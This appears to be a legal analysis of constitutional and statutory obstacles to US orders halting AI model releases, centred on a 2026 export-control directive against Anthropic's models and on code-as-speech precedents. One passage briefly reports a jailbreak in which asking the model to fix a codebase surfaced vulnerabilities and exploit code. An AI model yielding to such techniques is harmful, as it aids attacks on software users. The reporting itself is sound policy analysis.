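# Constitutional obstacles to US government orders halting an AI model's release

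## How a model reaches the public, and how US courts test an order to stop it

A halt order is a binding government command to stop deploying an AI model, to withdraw it, or not to publish its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make the model work. A company that receives a halt order can challenge it under several parts of the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, and requires it to pay for private property it takes for public use. Executive officials also have only the powers the Constitution or an act of Congress gives them.

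Halt orders were largely hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government told the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Courts have ruled on very little like this, and most of the relevant law comes from older disputes over newspapers, encryption programs and bomb designs.

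### What a model consists of

Developers build general-purpose models by deep learning. They run a model through a vast number of examples and let an algorithm correct it, rather than writing out rules for it to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model as layers of simple processing units, in which a weight is the strength of a connection between two units. When the model makes mistakes in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights. SB 53, a California statute on the largest models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The legislation archive AGORA reproduces the statute's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

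The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how they connect and what each one computes. Most leading models share one design, the transformer. Engineers write the architecture and the procedures for training and running the model as ordinary source code. Training, rather than any person, produces the weights, which are an enormous file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and the architecture can run a copy of the model.

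A finished product has more software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI describes classifiers that check an answer while the model is producing it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause until a larger model has reviewed the conversation, and it withholds the answer if it fails the review. These checks run on the company's servers, so a person who downloaded only the weights would not have them.

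Writers disagree about whether a model's weights or its code has the stronger claim to constitutional protection. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights are pure speech, so laws aimed at them should face the hardest test, while algorithms are mostly instructions and should face an easier one. Mark and Scher (2025) argue the opposite in *Governing AI R&D*. They say the First Amendment probably protects training code because engineers read and discuss it, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. If either view is right, the outcome of a case could depend on whether an order names the weights, the code or the service.

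### Routes to the public

Most people use models through hosted access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards, or shut down the service.

In a limited preview, a developer gives a few selected users hosted access to a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when, according to The Information, it shared Mythos with select partners but not with the public. OpenAI did the same in June with its GPT-5.6 models.

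Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. This especially helps researchers and smaller companies, but the developer cannot take the weights back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. An order issued even a day after release can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it does not affect copies already downloaded. To prevent a release, the government therefore has to act before publication, when US courts are most suspicious of interference with speech.

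Researchers also share knowledge of how to build a model by publishing papers. A paper on a training method contains nothing to run, but a reader with enough data and computing power may be able to use it to build a comparable model. Not every lab publishes these details. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6's number of parameters, architecture, training data and methods. A ban on papers would therefore most affect universities and the companies that still publish their methods.

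The word "deploy" can obscure the difference between these routes. SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which covers both hosted access and open weights. An order that used this definition would apply to both, even though courts may treat them differently under the First Amendment.

### Bans, shutdowns, licences and requests

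An order that bans only the developer from publishing a model's weights does not bind anyone else who already holds a copy. To stop other holders from publishing the weights, the government would need another order or a general rule.

An order to switch off hosted access binds the company that runs the servers, and its customers lose the service without being ordered to do anything. The burden can also spread well beyond the people the government is targeting. The June 2026 directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for every customer.

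A licensing requirement, by contrast, binds every developer within a defined class before any of them has released anything, and each must wait for the agency's answer. The federal government has no general licensing scheme for AI models. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A commentary in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have made this compulsory without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some bills would mandate evaluation before deployment.

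An informal request is not legally binding. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. When the company moved to general release in July, a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, however, the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as de facto licensing and notes that the administration has not published it. The difference between a request and an order matters in court because a company that merely agreed to a request has no order to challenge unless it can show coercion.

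The official also cited the executive order as a bar on mandatory licensing, but section 3(c) provides only that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws and gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. The government could therefore send Anthropic a binding directive ten days later without contradicting the order's text, if another law supported the directive.

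Judges can also issue commands. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Two months later four nonprofits sued five companies to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). An injunction in either case would be a halt order binding the companies in that suit.

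### The questions a court takes, and their order

A company challenging a federal halt order usually sues the agency in federal district court. It pleads all its claims together, and the judge may decide the case on any one that suffices, though the legal questions have a natural order.

1. Did the official have legal power to give the order? Judges prefer to begin here, because an order without a legal basis falls and they can leave the harder constitutional questions alone. Mark and Scher stress the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight. They concluded in 2025 that existing agency powers would not support a licensing scheme for models. The government's 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on export control instead.

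2. Does the First Amendment cover the activity? Coverage is the question whether the Amendment applies at all. Protection is the further question whether the restriction is then unlawful, so a company can win on coverage and still lose the case.

3. Which test applies? This depends mainly on whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says, or content-neutral. Mark and Scher illustrate the difference with public service announcements: a ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based, and a ban on televising any of them after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. Strict scrutiny is the test for most content-based rules. The government must show a compelling interest and must pursue it by narrowly tailored means. Intermediate scrutiny is the test for content-neutral rules. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must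 not burden speech substantially more than that interest needs. If the order is a prior restraint, forbidding speech before it happens, the government may face a heavier burden still.

4. Was the procedure fair? Due process generally requires notice and a chance to answer. A company can raise this claim even if the First Amendment does not cover its model, since it has property and a business at stake.

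5. Does the government owe compensation? Here the order may be perfectly lawful. A company that succeeds gets money, and the model normally stays off.

6. What relief is available? A court can declare an order unlawful, set it aside or forbid officials to enforce it. The most urgent remedy is a preliminary injunction, which suspends the order while the case continues. To get one, the company must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm which a later judgment cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. New models appear every few months and lawsuits often last years, so this early ruling may settle the matter in practice.

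The source of the order determines which amendment governs some of these claims. The Fifth Amendment's due process and takings clauses bind the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause binds the states, and the Supreme Court has used it to apply the First Amendment and the duty to pay for takings to them as well. Florida's case against OpenAI therefore raises Fourteenth Amendment questions, while the directive to Anthropic raises Fifth Amendment ones. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment even though they are considering federal regulation. This error matters little, because the two due process clauses use nearly the same words and courts apply much the same rules of fair procedure under both.

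### Which precedents bind

A Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution binds every court in the country. Below the Supreme Court are thirteen federal courts of appeals, or circuit courts, most of which cover a group of states. A circuit court's published ruling binds the district courts under it, and courts elsewhere may follow it but do not have to. A district court's ruling binds the parties to the case but not other judges. An opinion that a court has withdrawn is not binding, even if people still quote it.

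Much of the law on code as speech has little authority as precedent. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. The most famous decision protecting code as speech came in *Bernstein*, a challenge to export rules on an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for the programmer in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case and never issued another. The best-known order against publishing dangerous technical information, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), came from a single district judge in Wisconsin and concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge had been right.

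Two appellate rulings that still stand, *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001), held that the First Amendment covers computer code but left the government room to regulate what the code does. Federal judges in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, are in the Ninth Circuit, so they may follow those rulings but don't have to. Supreme Court precedent firmly supports the scrutiny tests. The support is weaker for extending First Amendment coverage from speech to code, and from code to model weights.

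### Three test cases

Three hypothetical orders that differ only in what they halt help to separate the issues. In each, a federal agency orders one American lab to stop, on the grounds that the release would help people carry out cyberattacks.

- Case A: a lab has trained a model and announced the day on which anyone may download the weights. The agency forbids the lab to post them. Nobody outside the lab has a copy yet.
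- Case B: a lab sells hosted access to a model whose weights have never left its servers. The agency orders the lab to switch the model off for all users. The June 2026 directive is the nearest real example, although on its face it barred only foreign nationals.
- Case C: researchers at a lab have written a paper on a training method that makes models better at finding flaws in software. The paper contains explanation, equations and a few lines of source code, but no weights. The agency forbids them to publish it.

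## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the power behind it

The order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the government withdrew it before any judge ruled on its legality. The government had relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It had never before used that power to pull a commercial AI product off the market, as The Next Web noted in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

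### The episode by date

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in a cyber-defence project could use it.
- 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, though not lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check nationality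 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
- 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter, which the government had kept secret.
- 26 June: Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the same day.
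- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safety filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique that had alarmed officials in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The government's account comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and according to Sacks, the company refused.

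Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

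Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result but also had some outside support. Brown reports in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Axios the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

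Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak, which was his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

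Hoefer points out that Anthropic's defence depends on judging its model by what it added to the tools attackers already had. A government can also act simply because a model has a dangerous capability, since it may believe that the capability can't be recalled once it has spread. Hoefer found it hard to tell which approach officials were taking. The legal grounds Lutnick chose do not clearly require him to show that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, so Anthropic's comparison with other models would not have defeated the order by itself.

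### The "is informed" letter and its two legal grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a given transaction and takes effect at once. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

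Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), BIS may require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on such grounds. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada, so a ban confined to the listed countries would be easy to evade. That supports tight controls on foreign accounts, but it is a much weaker reason for barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick dropped that restriction for Mythos 5 after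 two weeks.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is almost exactly what Lutnick did. However, it covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether he had followed that process.

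Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about letters under § 744.22. To rely on § 4817 as well, Commerce would have to point to an earlier proceeding that had identified models like these as an emerging technology.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

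Under either provision, the government must show that Anthropic was exporting something. The 2018 Act defines "export" to include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A release means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing on either in speech or writing. A release inside the country is a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to the person's own country. If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian visitor, for example, then in law it has exported the design to Canada.

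When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, servers run the model and send back text without revealing its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

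Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the actual technology. An order covering only the weights would barely have affected customers. It would mainly have shut out foreign employees who work with the weights directly, perhaps including researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

One of the government's two serious replies relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The government could argue that if enough answers carry over the model's abilities, selling access slowly hands over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code.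 The comparison is imperfect because software can collect a model's answers automatically and in bulk. But distillation would better justify limits on bulk querying than a ban on a single question from a foreign student.

The other reply is that the answers themselves are technology. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use other items. If Fable 5 gave a user in Moscow working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify, and Anthropic would plainly have released them. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But the argument would cover only answers of that kind, and Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves without identifying any controlled item their answers would help someone build. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop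 the dangerous answers. A court would then have to consider the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Neither reply would support an order to cut off American citizens in the United States, because their use of a model on American servers is not an export under any theory. Lutnick did not claim that power. The government would need a different statute for Case B, where the agency orders a lab to switch off a hosted model for all users.

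### Published software and informational materials

Export controls do not apply to "published" software or technology, meaning software or technology made available to the public without restrictions on redistribution (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). Harvard Law Review describes this exclusion as a plausible argument for Anthropic because so many people were using Fable 5. That seems optimistic, since the public could use the model but nobody outside the company could copy or redistribute it.

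The exemption fits open weights much better. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions. In Case A, the lab could argue that posting the weights takes them outside the regulations. The government would answer that the lab had not yet published anything when the order arrived. The research paper in Case C has a stronger claim to the exemption, since open publication of research is one of its central purposes.

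Commerce might have avoided the "release" problem by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions. IEEPA lets the President block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury has used it to cut Russia off from certain cloud services. But unlike the export statute, IEEPA includes the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using these powers to regulate the import or export of informational materials. Two federal district judges relied partly on that amendment when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

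It is unclear whether the amendment would protect a model's answers, because the Treasury's rules exempt materials that already exist and a model writes each answer on request.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. According to Mayer Brown, the bill was still pending on 30 June 2026. The firm takes the bill to mean that legislators believe BIS does not yet have this power, although Lutnick acted as though it did.

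The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a very similar argument in 2022. Commerce had barred exports to a Chinese textile company over forced labour, and the company pointed to a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the relevant part of the 2018 Act. It argued that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had the power. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, replied that Congress may legislate to settle a dispute, or to make compulsory what was previously optional. He added that a later bill is not a legitimate guide to the meaning of an earlier statute. Both chambers had passed versions of that bill, but only the House had passed the remote access bill when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, so a court would probably give the remote access bill even less weight. The bureau's advisory opinions are better evidence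 that remote use falls outside the existing law.

### Presidential power without clear authority from Congress

If the export statute does not cover hosted access, the government must find its authority elsewhere. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion:

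1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on the circumstances.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. The action survives only if the Constitution itself gives the President the power and Congress cannot take it away.

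The government would place the June order in the first category, because Congress passed the 2018 Act. A challenger would argue that the Act does not cover hosted access, so the order belongs in the second. The President would then have little independent authority to rely on, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

The order is harder to place in the third category. Several justices in *Youngstown* stressed that Congress had considered in 1947 whether to give the President power to seize factories and had decided against it. Congress has not similarly rejected a power over remote access, and one chamber has voted to grant it. *Youngstown* would be a stronger precedent against a President who ordered a lab not to publish weights and cited no statute.

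Challengers could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency rely on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized so large a step. The June order is similar in some ways. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export law, and Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the order bound one company for 18 days and concerned foreign intelligence services, a subject on which Congress tends to give the executive wide discretion.

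The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on emergency powers leaves that disagreement open. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The administration had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts invoked the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, and the main dissent argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. A company could therefore cite the case to show that an emergency does not expand the powers a statute grants, but not as majority support for applying the major questions doctrine to a national security order. The ruling also left in place IEEPA's express powers to block and prohibit transactions, which a halt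 order would be more likely to use.

### Why courts start with legal power, and why that is difficult here

Judges take statutory questions before free speech partly because Congress can correct a mistaken ruling about a statute with an ordinary law. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not empowered the Secretary of State to refuse passports to suspected Communists, so it never decided whether such a law would be constitutional. An AI company that won on statutory grounds might lose its protection once Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act, whereas a First Amendment victory would bind Congress too.

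Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an action that exceeds the agency's powers. Congress exempted Commerce's export-control functions under the 2018 Act from that kind of review. That leaves challengers in the D.C. Circuit with a claim that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The challenger must show more than an ordinary misreading of the law; the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

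A legal challenge may fare even worse in the Ninth Circuit, where Anthropic has its headquarters. In 2021 a panel there held that Commerce's functions under the Act were effectively unreviewable, according to the summary in Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*.

This standard conflicts with the major questions doctrine. If the 2018 Act does not address hosted models, the government would lose under the major questions doctrine because Congress did not clearly permit the order, but would win under ultra vires review because Congress did not clearly prohibit it. It is uncertain which approach would prevail in an export case.

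*Changji Esquel* raises two more difficulties for a challenger. Katsas relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it. He also doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations. The best arguments against the June order come largely from regulations and agency practice: the definition of a release, the exclusion of object code and the advisory opinions on cloud software. A challenger would have to base them on the Act's own definition of an export instead, which offers less support.

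Constitutional claims have an easier route into court than statutory ones. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), judges do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress has made that intention clear. But a company cannot simply relabel a statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. A lab challenging an export order may therefore have to rely on the First or Fifth Amendment much sooner than judges would like.

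### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive and grant a preliminary injunction. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

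Legion alleged that the government had exceeded the limits of the export statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government could cite the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, and it could argue that IEEPA's protection for informational materials did not apply because Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA. The claim under the export statute was the strongest on its merits, but it would have had to meet the ultra vires standard.

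The court never reached any of this because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers, confirmed this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Had Legion continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot because no order remained to set aside. Courts make exceptions to mootness when a defendant could resume the conduct, or when a dispute is likely to recur and too brief to litigate in time. Legion would have had some evidence for both. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Kessler told the House in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order.

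## When computer code counts as speech: Bernstein and the cases after it

If a lab cannot show that officials lacked the legal power to halt its model, it will probably turn next to the First Amendment. Its free speech claim will fail, however broad the order is, unless the lab shows that the Amendment covers what the order stops.

The closest precedents concern computer programs. Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts ruled in disputes over encryption and DVD copying that programmers can express ideas in code. In February 2026, another appeals court held that anyone who claims First Amendment coverage must show that it applies to the particular code at issue. The losing side has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

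### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-size output from which nobody can recover the input. US export rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it.

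Bernstein described the method in an academic paper, in C source code, and in English instructions that followed the code almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" any of the three. They said the paper was exempt only after he sued in 1995. In 1996, control over civilian encryption passed to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export if foreigners could reach it. The same code printed on paper needed no licence, although officials reserved the right to control pages that a machine could easily scan.

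In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999), writing for two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel, held that this licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. She first had to decide whether source code was expression, and she relied on evidence about how cryptographers use it. They had told the court that they state their methods in source code because ordinary English leaves out details that can determine whether a method works. Colleagues can also compile the code and test whether it is secure. Fletcher compared this with the way mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

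It was also odd to call Snuffle a tool. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything, because Bernstein had left out the hash function.

The government hardly disputed that cryptographers express ideas in code, but it argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code, so programmers write source code at least partly for human readers. She added that if even a little "direct functionality" removed constitutional protection, officials could censor spoken words once computers could respond to spoken commands. People now direct computers in plain English, which makes her example stronger than it was in 1999.

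Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code because nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to express anything. She still left in place a lower-court order broad enough to cover object code, but only because she could not separate the valid parts of the regulations from the invalid ones without rewriting them.

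Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that an academic like Bernstein uses source code to convey ideas, but he thought the court should look at what people usually do with it. Most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret, not read the code. Nelson therefore saw the code as a building tool and exporting it as more like conduct than speech. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own work, but not ask the court to strike them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a valid point, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

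The panel's ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and announced that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's eligible judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government relaxed its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case and returned it to the district court. Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too burdensome, but in July 2003 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had sided with him on the First Amendment in the 1990s, ruled that he lacked standing, the concrete injury needed to sue.

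*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because its only surviving First Amendment rulings are Judge Patel's early district court opinions, which were the first to treat source code as speech.

### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its encryption controls applied to four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to send the same chapter abroad in electronic form. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that the function of source code overshadows whatever it expresses. Nelson quoted that ruling at length in his *Bernstein* dissent.

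The Sixth Circuit reversed the district court's decision in *Junger v. Daley*. Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The First Amendment plainly protects music, and programmers likewise prefer source code when they communicate with each other. He concluded that the Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

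Martin used "protects" to mean only that the First Amendment covers code, since he went on to say that the government might still win. He thought judges should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. He accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in exchanging code freely, but he sent the case back without deciding whether it did, partly because the Commerce Department had just amended its rules.

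*Junger* goes further than *Bernstein* because Martin did not require evidence about how a particular profession uses code. The decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A judge could read it narrowly, because it concerned only source code and the government had conceded that programmers use source code to share ideas.

### Vartuli, Corley and the three audiences

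The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has looked more closely at whom a programmer is addressing. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers expected customers to follow its signals mechanically, without using their own judgment, and the court held that the First Amendment did not cover software sold for that use. The court added that the same software could be speech if someone distributed it to convey information or opinions.

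A year later the court heard the case of Eric Corley, who published a magazine and website for hackers. In November 1999 he had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids distributing such tools. A district judge ordered him to take the program down.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley*, Newman (2001) held that DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, was speech. He reasoned that instructions count as speech when they convey information to a person, even if they also control a machine. A recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven, he wrote, and a novel written in object code, as ones and zeros, would be no harder to follow than one in Sanskrit is for people who don't know the language. He relied on undisputed evidence that experienced programmers can read even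 object code.

Judge Cheryl Krause of the Third Circuit later summarized the Second Circuit's approach in the 2026 opinion that appears in the appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). She distinguished three audiences:

- The computer. Commands that only make a machine operate are never speech, even though in a technical sense they communicate with it.
- The user. A program may or may not be speech to the person who runs it, depending on whether it conveys something that engages the user's mind. Clicking a mouse to start it is not enough.
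- Another programmer. Code that a programmer can read and learn from is speech, whether it is source code or object code.

A file posted online can reach all three at once. Corley could therefore win on whether the First Amendment covers code and still lose his appeal. Newman upheld the injunction under intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what DeCSS makes a computer do.

*Corley* is the best appellate authority for treating object code as speech. It gives little support for treating a file that no human can read as speech, because Judge Newman's reasoning depended on programmers learning something from the code.

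### Green and the appearance of agreement

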